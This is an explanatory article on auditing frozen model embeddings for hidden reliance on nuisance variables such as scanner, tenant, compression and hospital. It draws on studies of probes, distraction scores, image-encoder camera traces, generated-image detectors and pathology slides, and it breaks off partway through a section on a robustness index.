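# Auditing dense embeddings for hidden reliance on tenant, device, sampling cadence, preprocessing and post-event information

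## What embeddings are and why their contents are hard to check

An embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers that a trained model, called an encoder, produces for one input, such as a photograph, a sentence, a heart recording or a patient's record. Lists of several hundred to a few thousand numbers are common. *Substance or Style* (Rashtchian, Herrmann and colleagues, 2023) compared six image encoders whose embeddings ranged from 768 to 1,376 numbers.

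Training an encoder takes a lot of data and computing time, so organisations tend to train one, freeze it (stop changing its weights) and use it for many jobs. Someone with a narrower job then needs only a modest set of labelled examples. They run the examples through the frozen encoder and train a small classifier, the head, on the resulting embeddings. Medical researchers have begun to exchange embeddings instead of images, so the recipient may never see an image. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that they do this because embeddings need less storage, less bandwidth and less computation to train on.

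*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) shows each step from image to embedding to prediction. The study used 23,602 hip radiographs from 9,024 patients. Its encoder was Inception-v3, an image network trained on everyday pictures. The network turns an image of 299 by 299 pixels into 2,048 grids of eight by eight numbers, and each grid records how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image. Averaging each grid gives the 2,048 numbers that make up the embedding. The head was a logistic regression, which multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of fracture.

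Such a head is usually evaluated by AUROC, the probability that it scores a positive example (a fractured hip) above a negative one (an intact hip). Chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1. The fracture head reached 0.78. The researchers also trained models to predict 19 other things from the radiographs, five patient traits and fourteen details of hospital routine, and all 19 beat chance. The AUROC was 0.79 for predicting whether the doctor had marked the order "priority", slightly higher than for fracture, and 1.00 for predicting which model of scanner was used.

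### Five variables that should not matter

The scanner is a nuisance variable, a fact about how, where or when the data was produced that should not determine the prediction. A head that uses a nuisance variable is taking a shortcut, which means it relies on a cue that predicts the target in the training data for some reason other than the intended cause. Five nuisance variables are common: tenant, device, sampling cadence, preprocessing and post-event information.

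The device is the instrument that made the recording, such as one of the eleven scanners in the hip study. The tenant is one of several customer organisations whose data pass through the same system. In *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations* (2026), two detectors of unusual security alerts did worse than chance on a second tenant, whose input features did not match those of the first. Sampling cadence is the frequency and spacing of measurements. Badgeley and colleagues cite a study of hospital laboratory tests by Agniel and others, which found that for 68% of the tests associated with mortality, the timing of the order predicted death better than the result did.

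Preprocessing covers everything that software does to a recording before the encoder receives it. A fault at this stage can leave a trace as clear as a scanner's. In *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift*, Pritha, Wang and Hu (2026) found that a cropping error had emptied the image region around the liver in a quarter of their examinations, most of them from patients with cirrhosis. Post-event information is information that did not exist until after the event that the head should predict, and using it is post-event leakage. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) lists a well-known example among documented shortcuts, the use of a chest drain as a stand-in for a collapsed lung, which is leakage because doctors insert the drain after they have found the collapse.

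### Why nobody can read an embedding like a table

The laboratory study used a table with named columns, so the timing of an order could go into one model and the measured value into another. Badgeley and colleagues also had a table of hospital variables, and they left out everything that staff could not have known when they took the image. They could not filter the image features this way, because the bone and the scanner had both shaped the same pixels, with no named columns to separate their effects.

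Hidden information can also be spread across an embedding. When the researchers computed the directions along which the image features varied most, the scanner was the best predictor of position along eight of the first ten. Other work suggests that such spreading is normal and that the same information is also repeated in many places. *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023) shows that a large enough random subset of a layer's units works about as well for later tasks as the whole layer. For text, *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) finds no important difference between keeping the first coordinates of an embedding and keeping the same number chosen at random. An auditor who deletes the ten coordinates most closely correlated with the device should therefore expect the device to remain predictable from the rest.

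An auditor's findings also depend on the model used to read the embedding. A linear model can only weight coordinates and add them up. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) reports results for recovering geometric relations from raw input parameters, a task where chance was 0.125. A linear classifier scored 0.372, while gradient-boosted trees, which can combine numbers in nonlinear ways, scored about 0.70 on the same input. An audit that used only the linear classifier would have missed most of the recoverable information.

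All these checks require knowing which device, patient or tenant each record came from, and often nobody does. Without that label, the trace of the source remains in the signal but can't be tested for. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (Sharma and Tapadiva, 2026) studied four public collections of blood-cell images but could not keep patients apart in its tests, because the collections did not consistently include patient identifiers. *PhysioTRACE* (Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues, 2026) reports that benchmarks for heart and brain recordings usually combine the device, the site and the preprocessing into one "domain" label.

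### Why training leaves the traces in

Many encoders learn by reconstructing hidden parts of their inputs. Filling in a patch of a photograph requires the right brightness, colour cast and grain as well as the right object, so information about the camera and the processing helps. To measure how much of this information embeddings retain, Rashtchian and colleagues altered photographs in 30 ways, such as blurring, adding noise and recolouring, and trained a small network to identify the alteration from the embedding alone. For the two encoders that had learned by filling in hidden patches, the network was right in 98.3% and 97.7% of cases, compared with about 3% for guessing.

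Another common method, contrastive training, trains an encoder to give altered copies of one image similar embeddings and different images different ones. This discards some nuisance information, but less than one might hope. The contrastive encoder in the same comparison, SimCLR, had become fairly insensitive to hue, saturation and brightness, yet the network still identified the alteration correctly 93.1% of the time. Blur remained detectable even though SimCLR's training includes blurred copies. Training an encoder to separate different examples can also preserve nuisance information. When training data come from several sources, anything that distinguishes the sources helps to tell recordings apart, and Mussabayeva and colleagues give this, along with reconstruction, as a reason why encoders retain information about the recording setup.

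Training on labels also favors keeping nuisance variables that are correlated with the label. In the hip data, 15 of the 19 patient and hospital variables were associated with fracture at a statistically significant level, so a model trained on such data predicts fracture better if it keeps information about them.

Embeddings can reveal where data came from even when the model is untrained. Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, used embeddings from a model pretrained on about 41,000 brain scans to predict the site where a scan was taken. The predictions scored 0.948, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Embeddings from the same architecture with random weights scored 0.956. The scans themselves, shrunk to 12 by 12 by 12 values and not passed through either network, scored 0.95. The site information was therefore already in the scans, and both networks preserved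 it.

### Decodable, relied on, harmful

An auditor can ask whether a nuisance variable is decodable from an embedding, whether a head relies on it, and whether that reliance causes harm. A variable is decodable if a probe, which is a classifier trained to predict the variable from the embedding, does better than chance. A head relies on a variable if its decisions change when only the link between that variable and the target changes. Whether this reliance causes harm depends on who uses the predictions and for what.

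Being able to decode a property from an embedding does not establish that the model relies on it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, demonstrated this with sentence encoders trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They built a training set of only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. A probe on one of the resulting encoders still told past from present tense with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for the same encoder trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of the tense information came from pretrained word vectors. In medical imaging, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, called it unclear how to establish that a model uses a characteristic it encodes. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The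 Wild* (2023) notes that encoding a demographic attribute does not by itself imply unfair treatment, since the model may not use it.

High accuracy does not rule out reliance on a nuisance variable either. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) shows this with a simple example. Let *T* be the target and *N* the nuisance variable, each either 0 or 1, and compare the score *T* with the score *T* + 0.5*N*. The second score is at least 1 for every positive example and at most 0.5 for every negative one, so both scores rank perfectly and have an AUROC of 1, even though the second changes whenever *N* does.

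Something close to this happens with real models. Klein trained many linear readouts on the internal states of two language models to tell surgeons' biographies from nurses', using training data in which 90% of the biographies matched the gender stereotype for the occupation. Dozens of the readouts were statistically equivalent in accuracy. Klein then changed only the gender of the person in each test biography. In one of the two language models, the occupation score shifted by 9% of the distance between the average surgeon and the average nurse for some of these readouts, and by 42% for others. When gender and occupation were unrelated in the training data, the net shift mostly disappeared. The language model was the same throughout, so the reliance on gender came from the readout and its training data, and inspecting the embedding alone could not have revealed how large it was.

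Whether reliance causes harm is just as uncertain. A head that relies on which scanner was used may give useful predictions as long as the same hospital sends the same kinds of patient to the same machines. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) introduces a direct test for shortcuts in radiology and dermatology models, and reports cases where a model performed unequally across patient groups for reasons other than shortcut learning.

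The hip study shows probable reliance and one kind of harm it can cause. On a test set in which fractured and intact hips had similar patient traits and hospital variables, the fracture head's AUROC dropped from 0.78 to 0.52, which is indistinguishable from guessing. A random test set of about the same size gave 0.77, so the smaller sample does not explain the drop. The matched patients may have been somewhat harder to diagnose, but another group's hip-fracture model held at 0.99 in a similar test, though with fewer variables available for matching. If the head's score reflects a patient's age and recent fall, a radiologist who already knows about them will count them twice. The researchers simulated this by combining the score with patient data as if the two were independent. This gave an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together. The loss is small, but it could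 be much larger at a hospital whose scanners serve different patients.

### Probes and their controls

To build a probe, an auditor computes embeddings for records whose nuisance variable is known, trains a classifier to predict that variable from the embeddings, and tests it on held-out records. The encoder must stay frozen, because otherwise training the probe could add information about the variable to the embeddings. Because the method is so simple, people have long trusted its results too readily.

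Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, pointed out that if an embedding preserves its input without loss, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough data can learn any task from it. Success may then reflect the probe's capacity more than anything about the embedding. To check for this, they used a control task. The real task was to label words as nouns, verbs and so on, with 45 possible tags. For the control, they assigned each distinct word a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could succeed only by recognising the word and recalling its tag. A small neural network and a linear probe scored almost the same on the real task, 97.3% and 97.2%, but on the control task the network scored 92.8% and the linear probe 71.2%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the real and control scores selectivity, which was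 4.5 points for the network and 26.0 for the linear probe.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind selectivity that success on random labels comes from the probe alone, after selectivity results for one kind of probe contradicted the paper's other evidence. The objection has merit because a probe can recall a word's random tag only if the embedding still identifies the word. Control tasks are still used, however, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents them as the baseline for judging probe accuracy.

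In an audit for device or tenant information, patients play the same role as words in Hewitt and Liang's experiment. A flexible probe can memorise which device recorded each patient, then score well on a test that contains other images of the same patients. The defence is a group-held-out split, in which no member of a chosen group appears in both the training and test data. The group may be patients, devices, hospitals or tenants, depending on the question. A probe that predicts the device needs a test on new patients but familiar devices, because it can only predict device labels that were in its training data. A head meant for new equipment needs a test on a device that contributed no training data.

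The effect of the split can depend on the encoder. Pritha and colleagues trained heads to find tumours in small patches of lymph-node tissue. With DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder, AUROC was 0.998 when patches from one patient could fall on both sides of the split and 0.849 when they could not. AUROC fell far less for two encoders specialised in tissue, from 1.000 to 0.990 and 0.985.

Rahbar recommends repeating every probe of a brain-scan model on the untrained encoder and on the raw input, two further controls that show where a decodable variable came from. It is equally worthwhile to run a test on data that contain no trace of the variable. Cajas and colleagues assembled 13 methods that look for shortcuts using only embeddings and labels, which suits encoders that outsiders can reach only as a paid service. Three of the methods reported a shortcut every time they were run on artificial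 embeddings that contained none.

### Two devices, one misleading score

Suppose devices A and B have each recorded 100 patients, and 80 of the patients on A are ill, compared with 20 on B. A head that has learned to use only the device information in the embedding gives every patient on A the same high score and every patient on B the same low score.

AUROC compares each ill patient's score with each healthy patient's score. With 100 patients in each group, there are 10,000 pairs. A pair counts fully if the ill patient scores higher and counts half if the scores are tied.

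| Ill patient on | Healthy patient on | Number of pairs | Ranking | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 80 × 80 = 6,400 | right | 6,400 |
| A | A | 80 × 20 = 1,600 | tie | 800 |
| B | B | 20 × 80 = 1,600 | tie | 800 |
| B | A | 20 × 20 = 400 | wrong | 0 |

The credits add up to 8,000, so the AUROC is 0.8, a little better than the real fracture head's. Within either device, every pair is a tie because the head cannot tell the patients apart, so the AUROC is 0.5. If 20 patients on A and 80 on B are ill instead, and the head is unchanged, the right and wrong pairs swap, the credits add up to 2,000 and the AUROC drops to 0.2. For a score that takes only two values, He et al. give the AUROC as ½ + β/2, where β is the share of ill patients who are on device A minus the share of healthy patients who are on it. β is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 in the original arrangement and −0.6 in the reversed one.

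In practice, a head uses both device information and signs of illness, so its scores would change less. The reversal still shows what reliance means, and Mussabayeva and colleagues have based a formal test for heart and brain recordings on it.

In the liver study, the faulty crop set nearly all the features of 115 examinations to zero, and the link between those zeros and cirrhosis happened to reverse between scanners. On two of the three scanners, 74 of the 93 affected examinations came from patients with cirrhosis. On the third, none of the 22 did. A classifier trained on the first two scanners could learn that zeros mean cirrhosis, which was wrong on the third, and its AUROC there was 0.171. When Pritha and colleagues mixed all three scanners in the training and test data, the score on the third scanner was 0.726, which gave no sign of the error. With the crop repaired, the two scores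 were 0.519 and 0.568, respectively. The study's features came from fixed formulas for shape and texture, not from a trained encoder, but a head on embeddings can make the same error.

The mixed test had hidden the fault because the training data also included examinations from the third scanner. The fault appeared only when the researchers left that scanner out of training, and splitting by patient would not have revealed it. Their main measure counted only pairs of patients from the same scanner, so recognising the scanner could not improve the score. They also checked whether decodability would have served as a warning. Across 13 sets of features, how easily the scanner could be decoded did not predict how well a head ranked patients on a scanner absent from its training data. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.37 (p = 0.21), but 13 points are too few to rule out a moderate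 relationship.

A poor result on a held-out group doesn't show what caused it. The heads that Sharma and Tapadiva trained on blood cells were nearly perfect on the collection they were trained on, but their scores fell by 34% to 72% on three others. The scanner, the laboratory and the slide preparation had all changed, and any of these changes could lower the scores of a head that had not learned a shortcut.

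An obvious response to a troublesome variable is to erase it by changing the embeddings so that a chosen class of probes can no longer recover it. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) stress in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* that linear methods protect only against linear probes, and that a nonlinear probe can readily recover what was removed. Erasure may also remove useful signal when the variable and the target are correlated. The head can still rely on the variable even after erasure. In Klein's surgeon-and-nurse experiment, removing the average gender difference before training reduced the effect of a gender swap from 22% to 7% of the distance between the two occupations.

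## Photographs: camera and compression traces in image encoders

Photographs are a convenient first case because an auditor can control the nuisance variable. Resaving a picture at a lower quality changes its compression but not its subject, whereas an auditor cannot go back and scan last year's patients on a different machine. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, used this control to test 47 frozen encoders for traces of cameras and image processing.

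Twenty-four of the encoders were trained to match pictures with their captions; the best known of these is OpenAI's CLIP. Another eleven were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled by subject. The remaining twelve, which include the DINO and DINOv2 models, were self-supervised, meaning they were trained on pictures without captions or labels.

Four of the variables tested describe image processing: JPEG compression, sharpening, the amount of resizing, and interpolation (the formula that computes new pixels when a picture changes size). JPEG compression shrinks a file by discarding detail that viewers hardly notice. The researchers used six JPEG settings, combining three quality levels (75, 85 and 95) with colour stored at either the same resolution as brightness or a lower one. Eight more variables describe the camera and its settings, including manufacturer, model,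 aperture and focal length.

### Reading the settings from an embedding

The basic measurement, metadata prediction, is the accuracy of a linear probe that predicts a setting from the embedding alone. For the processing variables, Ramos and colleagues assigned each training picture a setting at random, so the subject of the picture could not help the probe. On ImageNet, the best caption-trained encoders exceeded 80% for compression (chance is 16.7%) and for sharpening and resizing (chance is 33.3% for each). Interpolation was the hardest to predict, though the best encoders were still well above the 25% expected by chance. The pictures had already undergone some processing before they reached ImageNet, so the probe had to detect the new setting on top of the old one.

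Nobody can randomly assign a camera to an existing photograph, so the researchers collected FlickrExif to study the camera variables. It contains 356,459 Flickr photographs with their Exif tags, which the camera writes into each file to record equipment and settings. The researchers took no more than ten pictures per photographer per month and included no photographer in both the training and test data.

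A probe could still have relied on the subject of the photograph. People photograph birds with long lenses, for example, so a probe could infer the focal length from the bird. The researchers therefore masked the middle 95% of each picture, leaving a border too thin to identify the subject reliably. Probes still predicted the manufacturer with more than 20% accuracy on every caption-trained encoder, and more than 30% on some, compared with 11.1% for guessing among nine manufacturers. The manufacturer is clearly decodable, although the probes were wrong most of the time. The probes did better on unmasked pictures, which suggests that subjects and camera settings are correlated in ordinary photographs.

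The camera results also show that an audit's preprocessing can mislead. In the conference version of their study, Ramos and colleagues blanked out 90% of each picture and reported that self-supervised encoders retained much less camera information than most caption-trained ones. For the revised version, they resized and cropped the pictures the same way for every encoder, and blanked out the middle only after cropping. The gaps between the groups narrowed, and self-supervised encoders did best on some camera variables. Part of the original difference seems to have come from how much of each picture the encoders received.

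### When compression changes the answer

Ramos and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour classifier to test whether these traces affect recognition. It stores the embeddings of labelled pictures and labels a new picture, the query, with the most common label among those with the most similar embeddings (ten for ImageNet). It has no weights to train, so its answers depend directly on which embeddings are close together.

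Suppose the query is a picture of a heron, saved at quality 75. The researchers compared five ways of processing the stored pictures:

| Arrangement | Stored herons | All other stored pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Same everywhere (baseline) | 75 | 75 |
| Different everywhere | 95 | 95 |
| Random | any setting | any setting |
| Right matches share the query's setting | 75 | 95 |
| Wrong matches share the query's setting | 95 | 75 |

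The distraction score is the absolute difference in accuracy between the last two arrangements. It is zero if compression has no influence on which neighbours are nearest. The two arrangements differ only in the link between compression setting and subject, so the score measures reliance on the setting when the head is a nearest-neighbour classifier.

Ramos and colleagues show the ten nearest neighbours of one query image for a caption-trained ConvNeXt encoder. Four had the right subject when all images had the same compression. This rose to eight when images of the right subject shared the query's compression, and fell to two when images of the wrong subject shared it instead. Across the 47 encoders, compression had the largest effect on accuracy, followed by sharpening and resizing. Caption-trained encoders were the most affected and self-supervised ones the least. Interpolation mostly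 made no meaningful difference, even though a probe could decode it from the better encoders.

Accuracy typically falls only slightly below the baseline in the random arrangement and the one with a different setting everywhere. Standard robustness tests resemble the latter because they alter all the test pictures and measure the drop in accuracy. An encoder could pass such a test and still fail badly when compression correlates with the wrong subject.

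No real collection looks like the two extreme arrangements, which require a separate stored collection for each query, built with knowledge of the right answer. A trained head can also learn to ignore a setting, which a nearest-neighbour classifier cannot do. Rashtchian and colleagues also trained their small network to name both the subject of a picture and the alteration, and found that it did both well. Embeddings with more information about alterations performed no worse on unfamiliar kinds of picture. But they had applied every alteration to every picture, so the alteration carried no information about the subject that the network could use. Their result is compatible with the distraction scores because the trace does little damage while it is unrelated to the subject.

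A retrieval test comes closer to ordinary use. The researchers built a collection called PairCams by photographing 730 objects and scenes twice from the same angle, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. The task is to find the partner of a given picture. Recall at 1 is the share of queries for which the partner ranks first. The researchers measured it once with wrong candidates from the same type of camera as the query and once with wrong candidates from the other type. The camera distraction score is the gap between the two recall values.

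Every encoder did worse when the wrong candidates came from the same type of camera as the query, and caption-trained encoders had the largest drops. Recall could fall from almost perfect to below 0.85. This situation is quite plausible, since someone might search a folder of phone pictures for the one taken with an old camera. The test cannot separate the effects of the lens and sensor from those of the device's software, because phones and older cameras differ in all three.

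### Correlation in the training data

Ramos and colleagues suspected that the traces survive because most caption-trained encoders learn without heavy augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of each picture. They trained a CLIP-type encoder with and without random colour changes, conversion to grey and blurring. With augmentation, processing settings were much harder to decode and caused much less distraction. The drop in decodability was smaller and less consistent for camera settings. Augmentation cannot be the whole explanation, however, because SigLIP encoders also learn from captions without heavy augmentation, yet they contain less information about compression than other caption-trained encoders.

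A year later, *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) proposed a cause in the training data. Photographs of one subject may tend to come from similar cameras or websites, so an encoder would predict the subject better by keeping their traces, as with the hospital variables in the hip data. Here, though, people would not be able to see the shortcut.

They measured how closely settings and subjects go together with Cramér's V, a measure of association between two variables whose values are categories. V is 0 when the variables are unrelated and 1 when the association is as strong as it can be. It equals √(χ² / (*n*(*m* − 1))), where *n* is the number of pictures and *m* is the number of categories of whichever variable has fewer. To get χ², one takes each combination of categories, squares the difference between the actual count and the count expected if the variables were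 unrelated, divides by the expected count, and adds up the results. In the example of two devices with 80 and 20 ill patients out of 100 each, V is 0.6.

V between JPEG settings and subjects was 0.047 in ImageNet-1k, which has 1,000 classes, and 0.067 in the much larger ImageNet-21k. Both values are small, and with so many classes the plain formula would give roughly 0.03 and 0.04 even for unrelated variables. ImageNet-21k's value is still higher after allowing for this. Stojnić and colleagues then compared encoders of four designs trained on each collection. Those trained on ImageNet-21k had more decodable settings and higher distraction scores. The two collections also differ in size and labels, so this comparison alone cannot establish the cause.

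The controlled experiment is much stronger evidence. The researchers defined 22 JPEG settings by combining eleven quality levels with two ways of storing colour, and assigned one at random to each ImageNet class. They then recompressed every training picture, using its class's setting with probability *p* and a random setting otherwise. V is roughly equal to *p*, so a *p* of 80% gives a V of about 0.8. Each setting belongs to about 45 of the 1,000 classes, so even when *p* is 100%, compression only narrows the class to those 45 or so.

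They trained a ResNet50, a standard image network, from scratch at each level of *p*. At *p* = 0, a probe predicted the compression barely better than chance, and less well than it did on a network trained on the original ImageNet. As *p* rose, compression became easier to decode and the distraction score increased. Two vision transformers, a different type of network, showed the same pattern, as did a ResNet50 when the researchers tied classes to image size instead of compression.

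Accuracy on the original test pictures fell noticeably once the correlation was strong, but it rose on test pictures compressed by the same rule as the training data. A developer who had set aside part of the training collection as a test set would have seen only the improvement, much as mixing all three scanners hid the cropping fault in the liver study.

Tying classes to compression also made resizing, camera manufacturer and aperture easier to decode, although none of these had a stronger link to the classes than before. The networks had apparently learned to keep fine pixel detail in general. Probes at different depths support this reading. In a ResNet50 trained on the original ImageNet, probe accuracy for compression rose through the first three of five blocks and then fell, so the deeper layers discarded some of the trace. When class and compression were strongly correlated in the training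 data, accuracy kept rising through the last block.

### The same test with captions

CLIP-type encoders learn from captions rather than from fixed classes like ImageNet's. For these encoders, Stojnić and colleagues used about 40 million captioned web pictures with Exif tags from Re-LAION-2B and sorted the captions into 6,238 topics by computer. They found intuitive correlations between topics and Exif tags. For example, pictures with captions about football tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

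The researchers drew three subsets of 6.4 million pictures each and measured the correlation, V, between the topic and the combination of manufacturer, aperture, exposure and light sensitivity. The first subset was a random sample, with a V of 0.255. For the second, they strengthened the correlation by keeping only the 40 most common topics for each combination, which gave a V of 0.396. For the third, they weakened it by evening out the topics within each combination, which gave a V of 0.166. They then trained encoders from scratch on each subset with CLIP's method.

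The strongest correlation consistently gave the highest distraction scores and the worst recognition of subjects, while the weakest gave the best recognition and tended to give the lowest distraction scores. Because the researchers selected pictures here instead of altering them, the subsets may also differ in other ways, though topics common in one subset were generally common in the others.

Probe accuracy did not follow this pattern clearly. Stojnić and colleagues call the metadata prediction results "less conclusive" and treat distraction as the key sign of sensitivity. An audit that used only probes could have missed the difference between these encoders, even though their nearest neighbours showed it. With interpolation, such an audit could make the opposite error, because the probe finds a trace that hardly affects recognition. A high probe score is a reason to run the distraction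 test, which can still be useful when the score is low or unchanged.

The correlation account also fits the self-supervised encoders reasonably well. They are not trained to predict labels or captions, so a correlation between camera and subject is less useful to them. Stojnić and colleagues note that these encoders are still somewhat sensitive to the camera, because two altered copies of a picture are easier to match if both retain the same camera trace.

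### Removing the traces, during training or afterwards

Augmentation during training can make an encoder less sensitive to processing and camera traces. The standard recipe for a ResNet50 already includes varied random alterations, and leaving any of them out generally made the network more sensitive. Adding blur reduced its sensitivity to processing but had little effect on camera traces. Combining blur with colour changes and conversion to grey, as in DINOv2's training, reduced sensitivity to both by a large factor.

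Most users receive an encoder that somebody else trained. For them, Stojnić and colleagues propose a linear layer that takes the finished embedding and returns a corrected one of the same length. They train the layer adversarially against a linear classifier that predicts the JPEG setting from the corrected embedding. In each cycle, they train the classifier for ten passes through the data and then the layer for ten, keeping the other fixed each time. They run ten cycles.

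The layer starts by leaving embeddings unchanged. Its loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, has three parts:

- The corrected embedding should stay similar to the original. This part has a weight of 40.
- Corrected embeddings of pictures with the same JPEG setting should be dissimilar, with a weight of 20.
- The opponent's prediction should be spread evenly over all the settings, with a weight of 1.

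The method requires the compression setting of each picture. Recompressing ImageNet provides this, so there is no need to identify the cameras that took the pictures. Closed-form erasure, by contrast, calculates its correction directly from statistics of the embeddings, without an adversary.

The researchers compared the remedies on a ResNet50 trained on the original ImageNet. The table's values are percentages, except the distraction scores, which are differences in percentage points.

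| Remedy | Probe: compression (chance 16.7) | Probe: manufacturer (chance 11.1) | Distraction: compression | Distraction: camera type | Subject accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3 | 23.8 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 78.2 |
| Augmentation | 30.7 | 21.4 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 77.3 |
| Linear layer | 31.2 | 19.4 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 77.2 |
| Both | 24.7 | 18.9 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 76.5 |

Each remedy lowered subject accuracy by about one point, and the two together lowered it by 1.7. That loss may not be worthwhile for an encoder with a distraction score of only 2.7 under the most adverse arrangement. But subject accuracy stayed the same or improved slightly for the widely used encoders that the researchers also corrected with the linear layer, including CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2.

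With both remedies in place, compression had almost no effect on recognition, but a probe could still predict compression noticeably better than chance. This is probably partly because the layer is linear. A new linear probe can undo any linear change to the embedding by giving the shrunken directions larger weights, unless the change shrinks them almost to zero. A nearest-neighbour classifier does not reweight directions, so even moderate shrinking helps it. The study used only linear probes, so these figures may understate how much information about compression remains.

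The layer was trained only against JPEG settings, but it also reduced sensitivity to resizing and to cameras. In earlier work cited in the study, by contrast, suppressing one shortcut strengthened others. The results may differ because JPEG settings, resizing and cameras all affect fine pixel detail, whereas the earlier work concerned dissimilar cues such as backgrounds and watermarks.

If the traces are a shortcut, removing them should help most on pictures unlike the training data. The researchers tested this on corrupted photographs, artistic renderings and sketches of ImageNet subjects. Adding augmentation to a ResNet50's training raised its accuracy from 44.2% to 45.0% on the corrupted photographs, from 34.5% to 37.7% on the renderings and from 26.4% to 30.0% on the sketches. The linear layer also helped many of the widely used encoders, especially the most sensitive ones. It sometimes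 made less sensitive ones such as DINOv2 worse, which is a reason to measure distraction before applying the correction.

### Detecting generated images

Traces that interfere with recognising objects may help distinguish photographs from computer-generated pictures. CLIP embeddings work well for this task, and Stojnić and colleagues attribute part of that success to the traces. They tested their own ResNet50 networks on it, using the single nearest neighbour to detect generated pictures. The network trained on the original ImageNet averaged 57.3%, not far above guessing. Networks trained on data in which compression was strongly linked to class did noticeably better.

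In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) surveyed common collections for this task, including the one whose method Stojnić and colleagues followed. Real pictures usually came from JPEG files, while the generated ones were PNG files, which discard no image data. An encoder sensitive to compression could therefore separate the real and generated test pictures by their file history without detecting anything about how a generator works.

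Grommelt and colleagues showed that detectors of generated images can learn to treat JPEG compression as a sign that a picture is real. They took a detector trained on pictures from the generator Midjourney and gave it real portraits that had never been compressed. It classified 80.45% of them as real. It classified 94.84% of the same portraits as real after light JPEG compression at quality 95, and 100% at quality 60. When the researchers removed the differences in compression and picture size from the training data, accuracy on pictures from unfamiliar generators rose by more than 11 percentage points for two kinds of detector.

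File format explains only part of a detector's results. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) describes a detector that seemed to improve as compression increased. Saving all the pictures again at the same quality halved this gain, from 0.022 to 0.011 in AUROC, but detectors still handled some generators better than others. A more thorough check pairs every version of the real pictures with every version of the generated ones, so that format no longer indicates origin. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026) reports that most trained detectors' results vary widely across such pairings, and in different directions for different detectors. Stojnić and colleagues' finding would be more convincing if it survived this check.

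CLIP embeddings may also reflect visible clues to an image's origin. In *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP*, Willi, Mathys and Graber (2026) paired real photographs with generated pictures of the same content and trained a linear head on CLIP embeddings, which reached an AUROC of 0.921. Among pictures of the same origin, the head tended to score those with clean framing and high clarity as more likely to be generated, and those with the texture of instant film as more likely to be real. A classifier restricted to 168 such describable features reached 0.834. This does not prove that the original head used those features, and invisible traces could account for some of the gap between the two scores. When Willi and colleagues applied the original head to an older collection of generated pictures, its ranking reversed and the AUROC was 0.094.

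Generated pictures can also carry camera and processing traces, so a detector cannot rely on their absence. Stojnić and colleagues trained a network only on pictures from the generator Stable Diffusion, all saved with the same JPEG settings. Compression could still be decoded from the network's embeddings with 29.9% accuracy. The distraction scores were 2.0 for compression and 6.1 for resizing, similar to those of a network trained on real photographs. The generator had apparently learned to reproduce the traces in its own training pictures, along with their links to particular subjects.

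## Tissue slides: the hospital in pathology embeddings

Hospitals leave traces in tissue images. To diagnose cancer, a pathologist examines a thin slice of tissue that laboratory staff have preserved, cut and stained, usually with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most other material pink. A scanner turns the stained slice into a digital slide. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) names tissue processing, staining reagents and scanners as sources of substantial variation unrelated to biology. Slices differ in thickness, dyes in strength, and scanners in optics and image-processing software. Since a laboratory tends to keep to one routine, these differences form a hospital signature.

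A digital slide is too large for an encoder to process whole, so software cuts it into square patches, often 224 or 256 pixels wide, and the encoder embeds each one. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) plotted one encoder's embeddings of lymph-node patches from five Dutch hospitals. Patches from the three hospitals that used the same scanner model formed a single cloud. The other two hospitals each used a different scanner, and their patches formed separate clouds. The scanner therefore probably explains much of the apparent hospital signature in that collection.

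The signature can become a shortcut when hospitals contribute different diseases. The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection used in much pathology research, has slides from more than 140 institutions. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) points out that each TCGA source code stands for one institution and one type of cancer, so the code reveals the diagnosis. An institution that supplied several cancers has several codes, which weakens but does not remove the link between institution and diagnosis. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, picked five cancers and five centres from TCGA so that each cancer came from several centres, though only breast and colon cancer came from all five.

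### Two versions of the robustness index

De Jong and colleagues tested whether disease or hospital has more influence on which embeddings are close together. For every patch, they found the 50 nearest neighbours and counted those with the same diagnosis and those from the same hospital. Their robustness index is the first total divided by the second. It has no upper limit, and a value above 1 means neighbours share the diagnosis more often than the hospital.

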